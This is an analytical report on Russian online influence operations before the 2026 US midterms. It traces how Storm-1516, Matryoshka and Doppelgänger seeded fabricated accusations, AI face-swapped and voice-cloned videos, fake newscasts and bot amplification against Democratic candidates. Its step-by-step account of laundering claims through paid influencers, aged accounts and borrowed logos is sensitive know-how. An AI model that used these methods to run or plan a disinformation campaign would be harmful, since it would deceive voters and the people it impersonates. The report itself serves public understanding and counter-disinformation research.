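# Russian influence operations in the final weeks of the 2026 US midterms

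## The October 2026 warning and the groups behind the campaign

In the autumn of 2026, groups that researchers link to the Russian state ran a covert online campaign to sway American voters before the midterm elections of 3 November. Researchers described the campaign to Shannon Bond of NPR, the US public radio network. Her report, *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), came out on 23 October, and the New York station WNYC also carried it. It lists fabricated claims about Democratic candidates, celebrity videos manipulated with AI, and fake posts that imitated real news outlets.

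The midterms, held halfway through Donald Trump's four-year term, would decide which party controlled each chamber of Congress for the last two years of his presidency. Americans were choosing all 435 members of the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Republicans held both chambers. *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation* (Landay, 2026), a Reuters story, put the Democrats' lead in recent national polling between high single digits and low double digits.

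Bond relied on researchers and two Democratic lawmakers. The researchers work from public posts, so they can see when an account appeared, who reposts it and what else it has spread, but they have no access to Russian government files. The lawmakers had read a classified intelligence report but could disclose very little of it. Some of the coverage that week did not distinguish between the two groups, which made the case look more official than it was.

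### Influence and interference

An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to shape what people in another country believe or how they vote. US intelligence agencies distinguish influence, which aims to sway voters or undermine their confidence in elections, from election interference, which they define narrowly as tampering with the mechanics of voting, such as voting machines and registration systems (Gazis, 2026, *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react if Trump alleges*, CBS News).

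A false story about voting machines is therefore still influence. Before the 2024 presidential election, Russian operators posted a fraudulent video that purported to show someone tearing up ballots for Trump. The operators never touched a real ballot and were targeting viewers' trust in the count. Everyday speech and many news stories use "interference" or "meddling" for both, but everything Bond described on 23 October was influence.

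### Storm-1516, Matryoshka and the people who track them

Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, described to NPR a method that is consistent from one campaign to the next. First, somebody posts a false claim on social media, or on a website that poses as a news organisation or think tank. This step is called seeding. Russian state media, bots (accounts run by software) and, increasingly, paid influencers then spread the claim in the hope that real people will see it and repeat it. Researchers call this narrative laundering, because the claim's origin becomes harder to see each time it is passed on. Accounts with large followings that repost the claim are called amplifier accounts.

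Linvill compared the paid part of the campaign to ordinary marketing, in which a company pays an influencer to praise a shoe. The influencers belong to the audience they address and know what it wants to hear.

Storm-1516 is researchers' name for a Russian operation that stages false accusations on video and spreads them through influencers to hide their source. Microsoft's analysts use "Storm" and a number as a provisional label for a group they are still investigating. Linvill said a hallmark of the videos is the face swap, in which AI replaces a real actor's face with someone else's. He and several research teams attributed to Storm-1516 the two fraudulent videos about James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, that appeared on X on 20 October. Those videos were the most recent case when Bond's report came out.

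Matryoshka, named after the Russian nesting doll, is a bot network that posts fake news reports under real outlets' logos. It is also called Operation Overload and Storm-1679 because different research teams named it independently, but all three names refer to the same operation. In September it sent out two waves of apparently AI-generated videos on X and Bluesky, some in the style of CNN, the BBC and The New York Times. NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026), a Ukrainian outlet's summary of New York Times reporting, listed Democratic candidates in nine Senate races among the targets, including those in Georgia, Texas and Alaska. The claims in the videos were false or unsupported. The network also spread the celebrity deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered videos in which well-known people appear to say things they never said.

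Four groups did most of the tracking: Linvill's laboratory, Graphika, Alethea and Antibot4Navalny. Graphika, a company that analyses online communities, attributed the September videos to Matryoshka. Alethea, a threat intelligence company founded by Lisa Kaplan, watches for hostile activity online on behalf of clients. Antibot4Navalny, which also uses the name Bot Blocker, is a volunteer project that follows pro-Russian bots. Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, reported in *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) that the project warned about the celebrity videos at the beginning of September, seven weeks before NPR's story.

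Alethea also found a third Russian operation, Doppelgänger. Social Design Agency, a Russian consultancy under US and EU sanctions, runs it. Its posts promoted the idea that support for Israel was crumbling in both American parties. The Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Росія активізує операції з впливу на американських виборців напередодні проміжних виборів* (2026), another summary of New York Times reporting, says that American officials who had read the intelligence reports did not know of the campaign Alethea had found. It adds that the agencies had, however, noticed Doppelgänger and its parent company becoming more active before the midterms.

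### What Russia wants from it

NPR gave the goals as deepening divisions among Americans, eroding their confidence in democracy and, "crucially", undermining US support for Ukraine. Linvill said that "the main issue for Russia is and has to be Ukraine." Kaplan told Bond that she had come to think of Russia as "a dark money PAC", the American term for a political spending group that conceals its donors. Such a group can be expected to advertise in every election, and Kaplan wants to find out whether the advertisements influence anyone.

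The researchers infer all these motives from the operators' choice of targets and themes. Doppelgänger's posts about Israel seem to fit the Ukraine explanation poorly. They have no obvious connection to Kyiv and make more sense as an attempt to widen an existing dispute among Americans. The attacks on Democratic candidates do fit, if one assumes that fewer Democrats in Congress would mean less help for Ukraine.

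That assumption is reasonable. Landay noted that Trump had in recent weeks eased sanctions on Russia and pressed Ukraine harder to stop fighting, which would give Moscow a reason to prefer a Congress that does not interfere with him. US intelligence agencies also concluded that Russia had tried to help Trump in 2020, and they assessed before the 2024 vote that Moscow favoured him again.

Neither Linvill nor Kaplan thinks the operators expect to convert many people. "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," Linvill said, but an operation can attach itself to a story already circulating and reinforce what people believe. Kaplan thinks that in the last weeks the operators cared less about opinions than about stirring up anger or fear, because those emotions can affect who votes.

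### The classified assessment

On 21 October, two days before Bond's report, Representative Jim Himes of Connecticut and Senator Mark Warner of Virginia spoke to reporters at the Capitol. Himes is the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, and Warner is vice chairman of the Senate's. Both belong to the Gang of Eight, a group of lawmakers who oversee the spy agencies and receive their confidential briefings. Eric McDaniel, in NPR's *Top 2 Democrats on Intel say they're preparing for Trump to claim* (2026), reported that the two men had received a classified report on several countries the day before from the office of Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Warner said that Iran was more interested in disruption in Europe, and that China was selective and often worked on local races.

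Warner said that Russia, as on earlier occasions, "is going after Democrats", while Himes told reporters that the Russian campaigns were also focused "in a bipartisan way" on people who had been "aggressive on Ukraine". Bond summarised the report as showing that Russia opposes candidates of either party who have backed Ukraine. These accounts can both be true if Russia chooses its targets for their support of Ukraine and most of them are Democrats.

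The public evidence, though, supports only Warner's half. Every 2026 candidate whom NPR, Reuters, Meduza or NV named as a target was a Democrat. When X announced on 14 October that it had blocked 13,000 accounts, it described targets across the political spectrum, but it was counting Iranian and Chinese operations along with the Russian one. Matishak (2026) reported in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*, a story for the cybersecurity news site The Record, that both lawmakers hedged about how explicit the Kremlin had been. They suggested that it was using American support for Ukraine as a wedge issue, as it had in the 2022 midterms.

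Himes was much plainer about vote tampering. He saw nothing to suggest that any country, including Russia, had "either the capability or the intent to do interference", and he contrasted that with "a pretty robust influence environment".

The report is not public, and both men who described it are Democrats talking about a campaign against Democrats. They also had a practical reason to get the finding on tampering on record early, because they feared that Trump would allege foreign interference in order to contest the results or seize ballot boxes. Himes had planned to respond by going on television and saying that he had received no such briefing.

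Still, the main points have other support. The New York Times reported on 18 September, according to NV's summary, that earlier classified assessments found the Kremlin had authorised a new digital influence campaign, and that US officials had no evidence of an attempt to interfere with voting equipment. The current and former officials among the paper's sources also thought the campaign was less extensive and less coordinated than some earlier ones. Five weeks later, NPR reported that Russia was stepping up its efforts. The two reports are compatible, since a campaign can grow towards election day and still be smaller than its predecessors.

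The finding that there were no signs of tampering carries less weight because fewer people are looking for them after cuts that the lawmakers themselves described. They told reporters that the government had cut back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, the office under Clayton that dealt with foreign influence campaigns, and had significantly reduced the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps states protect their election systems. Himes trusted the remaining analysts to be honest, but said that without people who have the technical skill to spot an intrusion, "you have a huge problem."

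Himes said he could not give details of the Russian misinformation because they were classified, so it is unclear what material the assessment covered. Warner mentioned fake AI-made advertisements against Talarico and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, but Landay noted that Warner was citing news reports. The fabricated Talarico videos went up on the same Tuesday that the lawmakers received the assessment, so it is very unlikely to have covered them. Meduza nevertheless put the celebrity deepfakes in its headline and added that US intelligence "says Russia is behind it", which goes further than what Himes and Warner described. They confirmed that there was a Russian campaign, but it was Clemson, Graphika, Alethea and Antibot4Navalny that attributed particular clips to it.

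The White House, Clayton's office and the CIA neither confirmed nor disputed the account of Russia's campaign in their replies. Lauren Bis, a White House spokeswoman, told NPR that Trump had done more than any other president for free and fair elections, and complained that "extreme Democrats and the media" dismissed concerns about voter fraud. Clayton's office told Gazis that Clayton was available to the committees' leaders at any hour, and the CIA said something similar about its director. The Russian embassy did not immediately answer Reuters, and Moscow has denied meddling in past US elections. Rick Crawford, the Republican who chairs the House committee, arranged another election security briefing for the following week.

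Congress should by then have received three intelligence assessments, which the law requires 120, 60 and 30 days before an election, but Himes and Warner said that none had arrived. They blamed Clayton's two predecessors, Tulsi Gabbard and Bill Pulte, and gave Clayton some credit for trying to catch up. On 15 October intelligence officers tried to hold a closed briefing for election officials, the first of its kind in more than two years, but postponed it because they could not get the secure video link to work.

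## Staged accusations against Senate candidates

On 20 October, an X account with few followers posted two videos in which a man falsely accused James Talarico of sexually abusing him when the man was a pupil. Within about a day, other accounts were putting the fabricated accusation in front of politicians and journalists, which is roughly what Storm-1516 aims for each time. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who run the Clemson laboratory together, were the first to identify Storm-1516. They tracked at least 52 false stories that they believed it had started between August 2023 and early October 2024, according to *Russian influence operations intensified ahead of Election Day*, Tuquero's (2024) article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

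### How a claim loses its origin

In Linvill's sequence, the seed provides a claim to share under a name with no visible tie to Russia. Influencers then bring the audience that a new account lacks. When ordinary users repeat the claim, their friends hear it from someone they know and have little reason to ask where it began.

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, hid the source of its stories in much the same way. Tuquero writes that in 1983 an Indian newspaper created by the KGB printed a fake letter blaming an American research facility for AIDS. Linvill said that with email, automatic payments and AI, "a handful of people" can now do the whole job in a couple of days.

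VIGINUM, the French government service that monitors foreign interference online, counted 77 Storm-1516 operations between August 2023 and March 2025. *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026), an unsigned YAC News article, summarises VIGINUM's findings on how the fakes spread. A throwaway account, or a stranger paid to pose as a witness, posts the fake. Websites that look like news outlets republish it as a report, and then Russian state media, embassies and other Russian networks spread it to a wider public.

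A fake news website gives influencers something to cite that looks like journalism. In September 2024, for instance, a fabricated story about Kamala Harris, then the Democratic presidential nominee, came from "KBSF San Francisco News", an outlet that did not exist. NPR's account of the Texas case includes no such website and no Russian state media. As far as anyone has reported, bots and a few large X accounts spread the accusation on their own.

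### Texas, 20 and 21 October

The preparation began in September, when someone opened an X account in the name of a real former student of Talarico's. *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, adds that the account also used the man's photograph. The profile gave its location as the United States, but X displayed a public notice that the user might be connecting through a proxy, which can hide a user's location. The operators then waited about a month, perhaps because they thought a brand-new account would look more suspicious.

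The operators chose the name with some care. Talarico taught English and language arts at a San Antonio middle school from 2011 to 2013, and a sceptical reader who checked the school, year and name in the fabricated story would have found that they matched. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) quotes the real man as saying that somebody had probably taken "pictures and posts" from his Facebook account. If he is right, the operators may have needed little more than a public profile to create their witness.

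The videos went up on the second day of early voting in Texas, according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026). Fifteen accounts that Linvill flagged as bots shared the post immediately. The shares may have made an unknown account's post look as if people were noticing it, or prompted X's software to show it more widely, but the researchers who spoke to NPR did not explain what the bots were for. Without further help, the videos would probably have reached few people.

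About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings shared one of the two videos in new posts instead of reposting the original. This probably helped the operation more than anything else anyone did that day. The new posts showed only the influencers' names, whereas a repost would have shown the original account's name and let readers click through to a month-old profile with few followers and a proxy warning.

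X had suspended the original account by late Wednesday, but copies of the fabricated clips, some with hundreds of shares, were still online the following Tuesday, according to *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story published by MPR News.

This was also the most fragile point in the chain, because it depended on whoever ran those three accounts. Shalev says one of them had 185,000 followers, but none of the better-sourced coverage includes that figure. Researchers had already seen all three amplify other stories they attribute to Storm-1516, so the operators had some reason to expect cooperation. If all three had ignored the video, the operation would have needed other amplifiers or been left with 15 bots and a new account.

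Other accounts soon began resharing the influencers' posts in replies to politicians and journalists, who have an audience and some standing. If a politician repeats the claim, or a reporter asks the campaign to respond, the rumour spreads beyond X.

This step fails if the people who receive the replies check the story first, and in this case checking took a day. On 21 October, Ed Payne of Lead Stories telephoned the real man, who said that he was not the person in the video, that Talarico had never abused him and that Talarico "was a great teacher". The stolen identity had made the story look credible, but it also gave fact-checkers someone to call. Payne also searched Google News and Yahoo News and found no established outlet reporting the accusation.

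How widely real people took up the claim is harder to establish. Alethea counted roughly 857,000 views of one video within 24 hours, but that doesn't show how many people watched it, and the AP did not identify who was sharing the surviving copies. National news outlets later covered the accusation, quoting a spokesperson for Talarico who blamed "AI deepfakes, foreign bots, and conspiracy theories". But that coverage presented the accusation as fake, which is presumably not what the operators wanted.

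### The fake newscast about Sherrod Brown

A one-minute video targeted Sherrod Brown, the Democrat running against Senator Jon Husted in Ohio. It imitated a report by WOIO, Cleveland's Channel 19, and its voiceover falsely claimed that four former staff members had accused Brown of sexual assault. Lead Stories' *FAKE Cleveland 19 Report* (2026) debunked it on 28 October. Lead Stories found no such report on WOIO's website and no coverage of such allegations elsewhere, according to Newsroom America's *Lead Stories Flags AI-Generated Fake TV News Clips and Fabricated Trump Post* (2026), a summary of the fact-checker's weekly round-up.

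The clip used the names and photographs of people who had worked for Brown. One of them, an intern from several years ago, told the AP that any claims the clip attributed to her were "completely made up". She objected to the use of her name and to the harm the video did to Brown. YAC News reported that a second former staff member and the station had also rejected the claims.

According to YAC News, the makers dubbed a synthetic voice over a genuine local broadcast. The former staff members appeared only in still pictures while a narrator made the accusation, so nobody had to impersonate them on camera. Hany Farid, a Dartmouth College professor who studies deepfakes, told the AP that it was a "fairly low-tech fake".

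A fake newscast has an advantage over the Texas confession because it looks as if journalists have already vouched for the claim. The Texas video showed an unknown man talking to a camera, so someone else still had to vouch for it. The Ohio clip therefore served the same purpose as the fake website in VIGINUM's sequence. However, viewers can check a fake newscast by looking for the report on the station's own site.

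Matryoshka makes fake news reports too, so the format alone is not enough to identify the operation that made the clip. Linvill connected it to Storm-1516 because accounts sharing the recent videos had earlier shared material from that operation. He judged both the Ohio and the Texas videos likely to be its work. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, separately linked the Brown clip to a Russian influence operation, according to Newsroom America.

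The coverage of the Ohio clip includes no timeline like the one for Texas, so it is unclear whether bots shared the clip at once. It is also unclear whether any of the three large accounts that helped spread the Talarico video also helped spread this one.

### A third target in Maine

YAC News wrote on 2 November that Storm-1516 had released fake videos about three Democratic Senate candidates, and named Troy Jackson of Maine as the third. Jackson was challenging the Republican senator Susan Collins.

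On 28 October, six days before the election, an X account called ALERT X posted a video made to look like a report by WABI-TV 5, a Maine station. It falsely claimed that Troy Jackson had threatened his staff with violence. Kim Petry, the station's general manager, confirmed the next day that the clip was fabricated and "was not produced, aired, or authorized by WABI", as quoted in Lead Stories' *FAKE WABI-TV 5 Video Falsely Claims Troy Jackson Threatened To Cut Staff* (2026). Petry added that it appeared to use a synthetic voice and that the station had asked X to remove it.

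It is much less certain that Storm-1516 made the Jackson clip. Lead Stories' fact-check does not mention Russia, and Newsroom America connects the Brown clip to Russia but not the Jackson one. YAC News does blame Storm-1516, but the sentence links to Graphika's post of 21 October, which is about the Talarico videos and came out a week before the Jackson clip.

The Maine and Ohio clips both used a local station's identity and a synthetic voice, and presented supposed staff members as the accusers. The false claim about violence also fits the operation's preference for material that makes candidates, in Linvill's words to NPR, "seem degenerate, seem corrupt, seem incapable".

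A copycat could have produced the same resemblance. The AP's story about the Ohio newscast was out by the evening of 27 October, when the Atlanta radio station 95.5 WSB published it, and the Jackson video appeared the next day. Not every election fake that week was Russian. A false story about Pennsylvania election workers, in the same Lead Stories round-up, started on a Facebook page that lists its category as "comedian". Checking what else the accounts had shared, as Linvill did for the Ohio clip, would help to settle whether Storm-1516 was behind the Maine video. On the present evidence, Jackson was the third Senate Democrat in these two weeks to face a staged accusation, but only possibly the third that Storm-1516 attacked. The wider list of nine Senate races from September relates to Matryoshka.

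All three candidates were in races that could decide control of the Senate. YAC News, whose coverage is critical of Trump, noted that no published evidence shows contact between Storm-1516 and the Trump campaign or any Republican body.

### The 2024 fabrication about Tim Walz

The fabricated accusations in the Texas videos closely resembled one from two years earlier. In October 2024, Storm-1516 released a video in which a man posing as a former student falsely accused Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota and Democratic nominee for vice president, of sexual abuse.

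The script relies on the candidate having been a teacher, as both Walz and Talarico were. It also sets the supposed abuse well in the past, 27 years before the election in Walz's case, so there are unlikely to be recent records or fresh memories to contradict it. In both cases the operators used the name of a real former student. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the Walz video as a case of stolen identity.

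The timing was also similar. Tuquero cites a post of 16 October 2024 from an X account in the former student's name, 20 days before that year's election. The Talarico videos appeared 14 days before the midterms. Both dates left time for the stories to spread, and many voters had not yet cast their ballots.

The operators prepared their audience more thoroughly in 2024. Days before the Walz video appeared, an X account posted screenshots of supposed documents that made a similar false claim. The video could then pass as confirmation of a story some users had already seen. Nobody has reported similar earlier posts in Texas, where the account seems to have started with the videos.

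The operators also changed how they made the videos. The Walz video was a "cheap fake", an impersonation made without AI, according to the AI Incident Database, although early reports had described it as AI-generated. The man on screen appears to have been an actor, which works as long as viewers do not know what the real student looks like. In 2026 the operators used AI to give their witness the likeness of the man whose name they had taken, which should be more convincing if someone looks him up on Facebook. The man himself called the result "very bad AI".

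The 2026 version was also exposed faster. On 21 October 2024, the Washington Post reported that Walz's accuser was a fake, five days after the post that Tuquero cites. In Texas, Lead Stories had the real man's denial within a day, and Graphika attributed the videos to Storm-1516 with high confidence the same day. Reusing the script may have contributed to this, because researchers who remembered the Walz case recognized it and knew that there might be a real former student to find.

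### Who gets paid

The best evidence that Storm-1516's distributors pay American influencers comes from 2024 and concerns a different fake. Less than a week before that year's election, an X account called AlphaFox posted a fabricated video of a supposed Haitian immigrant who planned to vote several times in Georgia. The American behind the account told CNN that Simeon Boikov, a pro-Kremlin propagandist, had paid him $100 to post it, Tuquero reported. Boikov had also paid him about ten other times. Warren and Linvill had found that Boikov plays a prominent role in distributing Storm-1516's material. The man did not check the video before posting it.

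This is good evidence because the man who took the money admitted it himself, but it covers only one influencer and one paymaster. The chain was also shorter than the one in Texas, since the paid influencer, AlphaFox, was the first to share the Georgia video. When a separate account posts a video first, as the operators arranged in 2026, an influencer can say he was only passing on something he found on X.

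There is no such admission for the Talarico video. NPR reported that one of the three large accounts had solicited paid partnerships on X, so its owner was willing to sell posts, but that does not establish that anyone bought this one. Linvill compared the Russians' general methods to Nike's marketing and did not apply the comparison to these three accounts specifically.

Some kind of arrangement is still plausible. Three accounts with a record of sharing Storm-1516's stories posted the same video about 12 hours after it appeared, which seems unlikely to be a coincidence. But an influencer who likes the message or wants the traffic might post it without being paid. Coordination would not prove payment either, since the accounts' owners could be watching the same channels for new material.

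How operators first contact influencers is even less clear. Boikov made the offer in the AlphaFox case, but Tuquero does not explain how the two men met. An influencer whose account advertises for partners is easy to approach, because a buyer can reply as any business would, without mentioning Russia. It is not known whether operators did this in October 2026.

The operation pays actors as well as influencers. Linvill's team found evidence that Storm-1516 has a record of employing West African actors, whom YAC News describes as migrants living in St Petersburg. If the Talarico videos are face swaps, like other videos from the operation, someone may have hired an actor for them too.

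The amounts seem small next to what American campaigns spend. If $100 is close to a normal rate, the operators could have bought posts from all three large accounts for a few hundred dollars. Money is therefore unlikely to be what limits Storm-1516. It would have more trouble finding accounts with a large American following that will post a serious accusation without checking it.

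## Fake news reports and celebrity videos

Matryoshka's operators mostly post through bots and fake profiles, relying on a news organisation's logo rather than an influencer's following.

### Layers of accounts and borrowed logos

The operators first create large numbers of fake profiles, according to *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026), by the independent Russian investigative outlet The Insider. Some profiles pose as ordinary people, others as news outlets or think tanks. They publish dozens of posts a day and imitate local speech. The operators also release identical items on several platforms at once. In another article, The Insider named X, Telegram, Bluesky and closed group chats, and described the typical item as a short vertical video in the style of a respected Western outlet.

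The nesting doll in the network's name refers to the way one set of bots hides another. According to TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology site, a few origin accounts post the doctored clip with a ready-made hashtag, and a larger set of seemingly unconnected accounts then spreads it.

Some of the reposting accounts probably once belonged to real people. *Operation Overload Impersonates Media to Influence 2024 US Election* (2024), by the American threat intelligence company Recorded Future, describes accounts that had posted years earlier, often in local languages, and then gone silent. When they became active again, they boosted the network's videos alongside cryptocurrency promotions. The analysts thought the operators were probably paying an outside service that sells engagement. An old account looks less suspicious than the month-old profile that Storm-1516 used in Texas, at least until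 someone checks its earlier posts.

Recorded Future found about 35 media brands, from Reuters and the BBC to PC Gamer, on the network's fakes in 2024. The operators also impersonated the FBI, the CIA and some of the organisations that investigate them, including VIGINUM, Microsoft and the Finnish company CheckFirst.

The videos ran for one or two minutes and combined real footage and photographs with the kind of background audio that news programmes use. One, released on 20 September 2024 under the BBC's logo, falsely claimed that Kamala Harris was hiding her Indian grandparents' fortune. It used a photograph that Harris had posted 12 days earlier for National Grandparents Day, so a viewer who looked it up would have found that it was real.

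Doppelgänger's operators also impersonate news outlets, but they copy whole websites. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) traced links in the operation's October posts to fake articles on clones of the Israeli site Walla! News and the French publications Le Parisien and Le Point. All three web addresses had been registered on one day in May 2025, and the operators held them in reserve for 17 months. A cloned site can satisfy a reader who wants to see the full article, but it requires people to click on a link, whereas Matryoshka's viewers only have to notice a logo. Recorded Future tracks the two as separate operations but has not ruled out an organisational connection.

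### Sixteen clips in two days

The Insider's Russian edition first reported the celebrity campaign on 12 September, about six weeks before NPR's story. It said Antibot4Navalny had given it information about 16 videos from the previous two days. At least eight posts on X on 11 and 12 September carried two videos each, which would account for all 16 if no video was repeated. Meduza dates the first reports to early September, but the warning it links to is The Insider's article.

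The clips showed CNN's logo and well-known Americans, including Julia Roberts, Sarah Jessica Parker, Christopher Lloyd, Alyson Hannigan and Jeri Ryan. They carried the hashtags #midterms2026 and #AllDemocratsAreCriminals. In the newsletter article *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms*, Lautman (2026) describes real footage with manipulated audio. The AI Incident Database lists the voices as reportedly AI clones.

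Most of the clips follow one script, in which a celebrity appears to say they have "learned something" about the Democrats so disturbing that they can no longer vote for the party. Each video ends with a request to share it and not to support Democratic candidates. Both the accusations and the celebrities' words are fabricated. The Insider lists false claims that Democrats use children "for their own purposes", popularise the rejection of family and faith, promote hormone therapy and are corrupt. The celebrities also appear to condemn the party for supporting "the Zelensky regime".

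According to TechCentral.ie, the videos use actors because people take a familiar face as a sign that they can trust the message. The script probably also depends on who the actors are. Many Americans assume that Hollywood actors vote Democratic, and many conservatives regard CNN as a Democratic channel, so the clip looks like an admission from the other side.

The clips are hard to believe. Robert De Niro, who appears in some of them, is among Trump's best-known critics. An American actor would also be unlikely to say "the Zelensky regime", a stock phrase of Russian state media.

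Some of the clips attacked individual candidates. One falsely accused Roy Cooper, the Democratic Senate candidate in North Carolina, of calling for another 12 to 15 million immigrants to keep groceries cheap. This claim is milder than the ones about children and sounds more like something a politician might say, so a viewer who already worries about immigration or food prices could believe it.

Similar celebrity clips had appeared before. In February, *Deepfake celebrity videos used to pressure Europe over Ukraine* (Paternoster and Schumann, 2026) described edited videos of Hollywood actors that pressed European leaders to force a peace treaty on Russian terms. *US celebrities unwittingly recruited to undermine Moldova's president* (2024), by DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, described older videos made without AI, in which American performers read out a Russian slogan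 against Maia Sandu, probably without understanding it. The performers were all on Cameo, a site where anyone can pay a celebrity to record a message, and the videos already had a hashtag and a television channel's logo.

### The October videos

By mid-October the network had gone well beyond the original script. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's reporters, who named De Niro and Cher among the faked celebrities and described "scores of other clips" that falsely accused Democratic candidates of corruption and other improprieties. They also found that bots were inflating the view counts.

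These invented corruption stories are in one way harder to deal with than the celebrity clips, because each makes a false claim about a different candidate's money and somebody has to check it separately. Anyone who has learned to recognise one clip of an actor denouncing the Democrats under a CNN logo can recognise the next.

AFP Fact Check, the French news agency's verification service, wrote that the videos "appear to be the work of" Matryoshka, while Bloomberg stated the connection as fact, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026), a machine-written comparison of news coverage. Antibot4Navalny had earlier given The Insider links to the September posts, and The Insider accepted these as confirmation that the accounts belonged to the network.

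*How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections* (Gordon, 31 October 2026) described fake reports bearing the logos of news outlets such as The New York Times and ABC News. The reports falsely claimed that famous actors had taken money to support the Democrats, and some used the September hashtag. This contradicts the earlier story, in which the actors had given up on the party. The contradiction may not matter to the operators, since few viewers would see both stories and each makes Democrats look bad.

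Gordon first blames these videos on "organizations like Storm-1516" and later cites Bloomberg's attribution to Matryoshka. Matryoshka is much more likely to be responsible, because the logos, the hashtag and the celebrities all match the September clips, which Antibot4Navalny traced to Matryoshka accounts.

### The 2024 campaign aimed at fact-checkers

In 2024 the network put much of its effort into contacting newsrooms, fact-checkers and researchers. The operators emailed them and asked them to verify videos that the network itself had made. Its accounts on X tagged media organisations with the same request and spammed the replies to their posts. CheckFirst identified more than 800 organisations that the operators had targeted since August 2023.

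Recorded Future judged that these organisations were "almost certainly" the operation's main audience, and proposed two reasons for targeting them. First, checking fake videos leaves fact-checkers less time for other Russian disinformation. Second, an article about a video, even one debunking it, brings the claim to readers whom the bots could not reach. CheckFirst found 250 fact-checks or debunks that mentioned the network's fakes, which Recorded Future called a moderate success for the operators.

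The operators also used other methods to make the videos look authentic. Posts often included a QR code with the word "verified" beside it. The code led to the real home page of an organisation such as the BBC, which did nothing to verify the video. The operators used AI voices as narrators, particularly in fake USA Today videos, and attributed invented research to respected organisations. In the last two days of the campaign, X accounts spread fake reports of voter fraud that closely resembled the network's earlier posts, according to DFRLab's *Investigation* (2024).

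The operators used the stolen logos, recycled footage, bots and AI audio again in 2026. In 2024 the synthetic voice was usually an anonymous narrator's, but in the September clips it imitated the celebrity on screen. The operators had earlier tagged posts with the names of outlets, such as #BBC and #FoxNews, which would help the fakes appear beside real news, but by 2026 they were using a slogan as a hashtag instead.

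The network had sometimes attacked both sides, though Recorded Future counted at least four times as many attacks on Harris as on Trump. The 2026 clips described in the published accounts all targeted Democrats.

The emails and QR codes do not seem to have been used again. The Insider, Meduza and Gordon mention neither. This is fairly good evidence for the QR codes, because The Insider had links to the original posts and described their logos and hashtags. It is weaker evidence for the emails, because reporters who study posts on X would not see messages sent to a fact-checker, and the fact-checker might not announce them.

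### Voters or journalists

The September clips were an odd choice if the operators still mainly wanted to occupy fact-checkers. The celebrities address voters directly and tell them what to do on election day. Fact-checkers can also check the clips quickly by searching CNN's website or asking an actor's representative, and because the clips share a script, debunking one helps debunk the others. In 2024 the operators also used supposed eyewitness material from particular places, which takes much longer to verify.

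The October clips fit the theory somewhat better, because checking scores of separate accusations would take a fact-checking team weeks. Inflated view counts might also help, since an editor is more likely to assign someone to check a video that seems to have 200,000 views than one with 300. But the inflated counts could just as easily be meant to impress ordinary users or whoever pays for the operation.

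The results are also a poor guide to what the operators intended. Meduza notes that the posts drew almost no likes or reposts, whereas Bloomberg, AFP and The Insider all covered them. The videos therefore seem to have had more success with journalists than with voters. But these journalists told their readers that the clips were Russian fakes, and The Insider withheld links to avoid spreading them. If any coverage counts as a success for Matryoshka, including coverage that exposes the fakes, no evidence could count against the theory.

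The theory was convincing in 2024 because the operators emailed fact-checkers directly. Without similar messages from 2026, it is more likely that the operators were trying to reach voters but mostly reached journalists.

### Many fakes or a few

Storm-1516's operators work much more slowly than Matryoshka's, averaging about four operations a month based on VIGINUM's count. Matryoshka's operators released 16 videos in two days in September, and they had put out seven within an hour before Sweden's election, according to The Insider's *The Kremlin's Matryoshka bot network brings Sweden's prime minister* (2026). The comparison is rough because a single Storm-1516 operation can include several videos, but the difference is too large for that to explain.

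The operators spend the extra time on preparation. For example, they opened one account a month before they posted the false accusation against James Talarico. A Matryoshka clip needs some public footage, a synthetic voice and a logo, and the operators can reuse the script with another actor.

The two operations also misuse different kinds of people. Most viewers don't know what the private individuals in Storm-1516's videos look or sound like, so they cannot notice a mistake. They could notice one in an imitation of Julia Roberts, whose voice they know, but nobody has to explain who she is, and a familiar face may stop someone who is scrolling past.

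Exposure is a bigger problem for Storm-1516 than for Matryoshka, whose operators still have all their other clips after a fact-checker debunks one. The real former student's denial left Storm-1516's fabricated Texas story without its only witness and wasted a month of preparation.

Of 135 posts from the network examined in one study, 134 drew little attention, Oremus and Jiménez of The Washington Post reported in 2025. The exception was a video falsely claiming that USAID, the American foreign aid agency, had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine. Elon Musk and Donald Trump Jr. both reposted it, according to The Insider's *Fake video about USAID shutdown shared by Elon Musk*. Experts told the Post that, with AI making fakes cheaper, this one success probably justified the whole campaign to the people funding it.

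This may explain the volume of fakes better than any theory about fact-checkers. Operators who cannot predict which fake a famous person will repost have good reason to make many. The October story about actors taking Democratic money resembles the earlier story that worked, and the operators may have been trying to repeat its success. None of the coverage of the 2026 celebrity clips mentions a repost by anyone like Musk.

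## False claims about ballots and polling places

Researchers who follow Storm-1516 and similar groups told NPR on 23 October that more false claims and fake videos were coming, and that they expected the operations to shift their focus to voting and ballot processing around election day.

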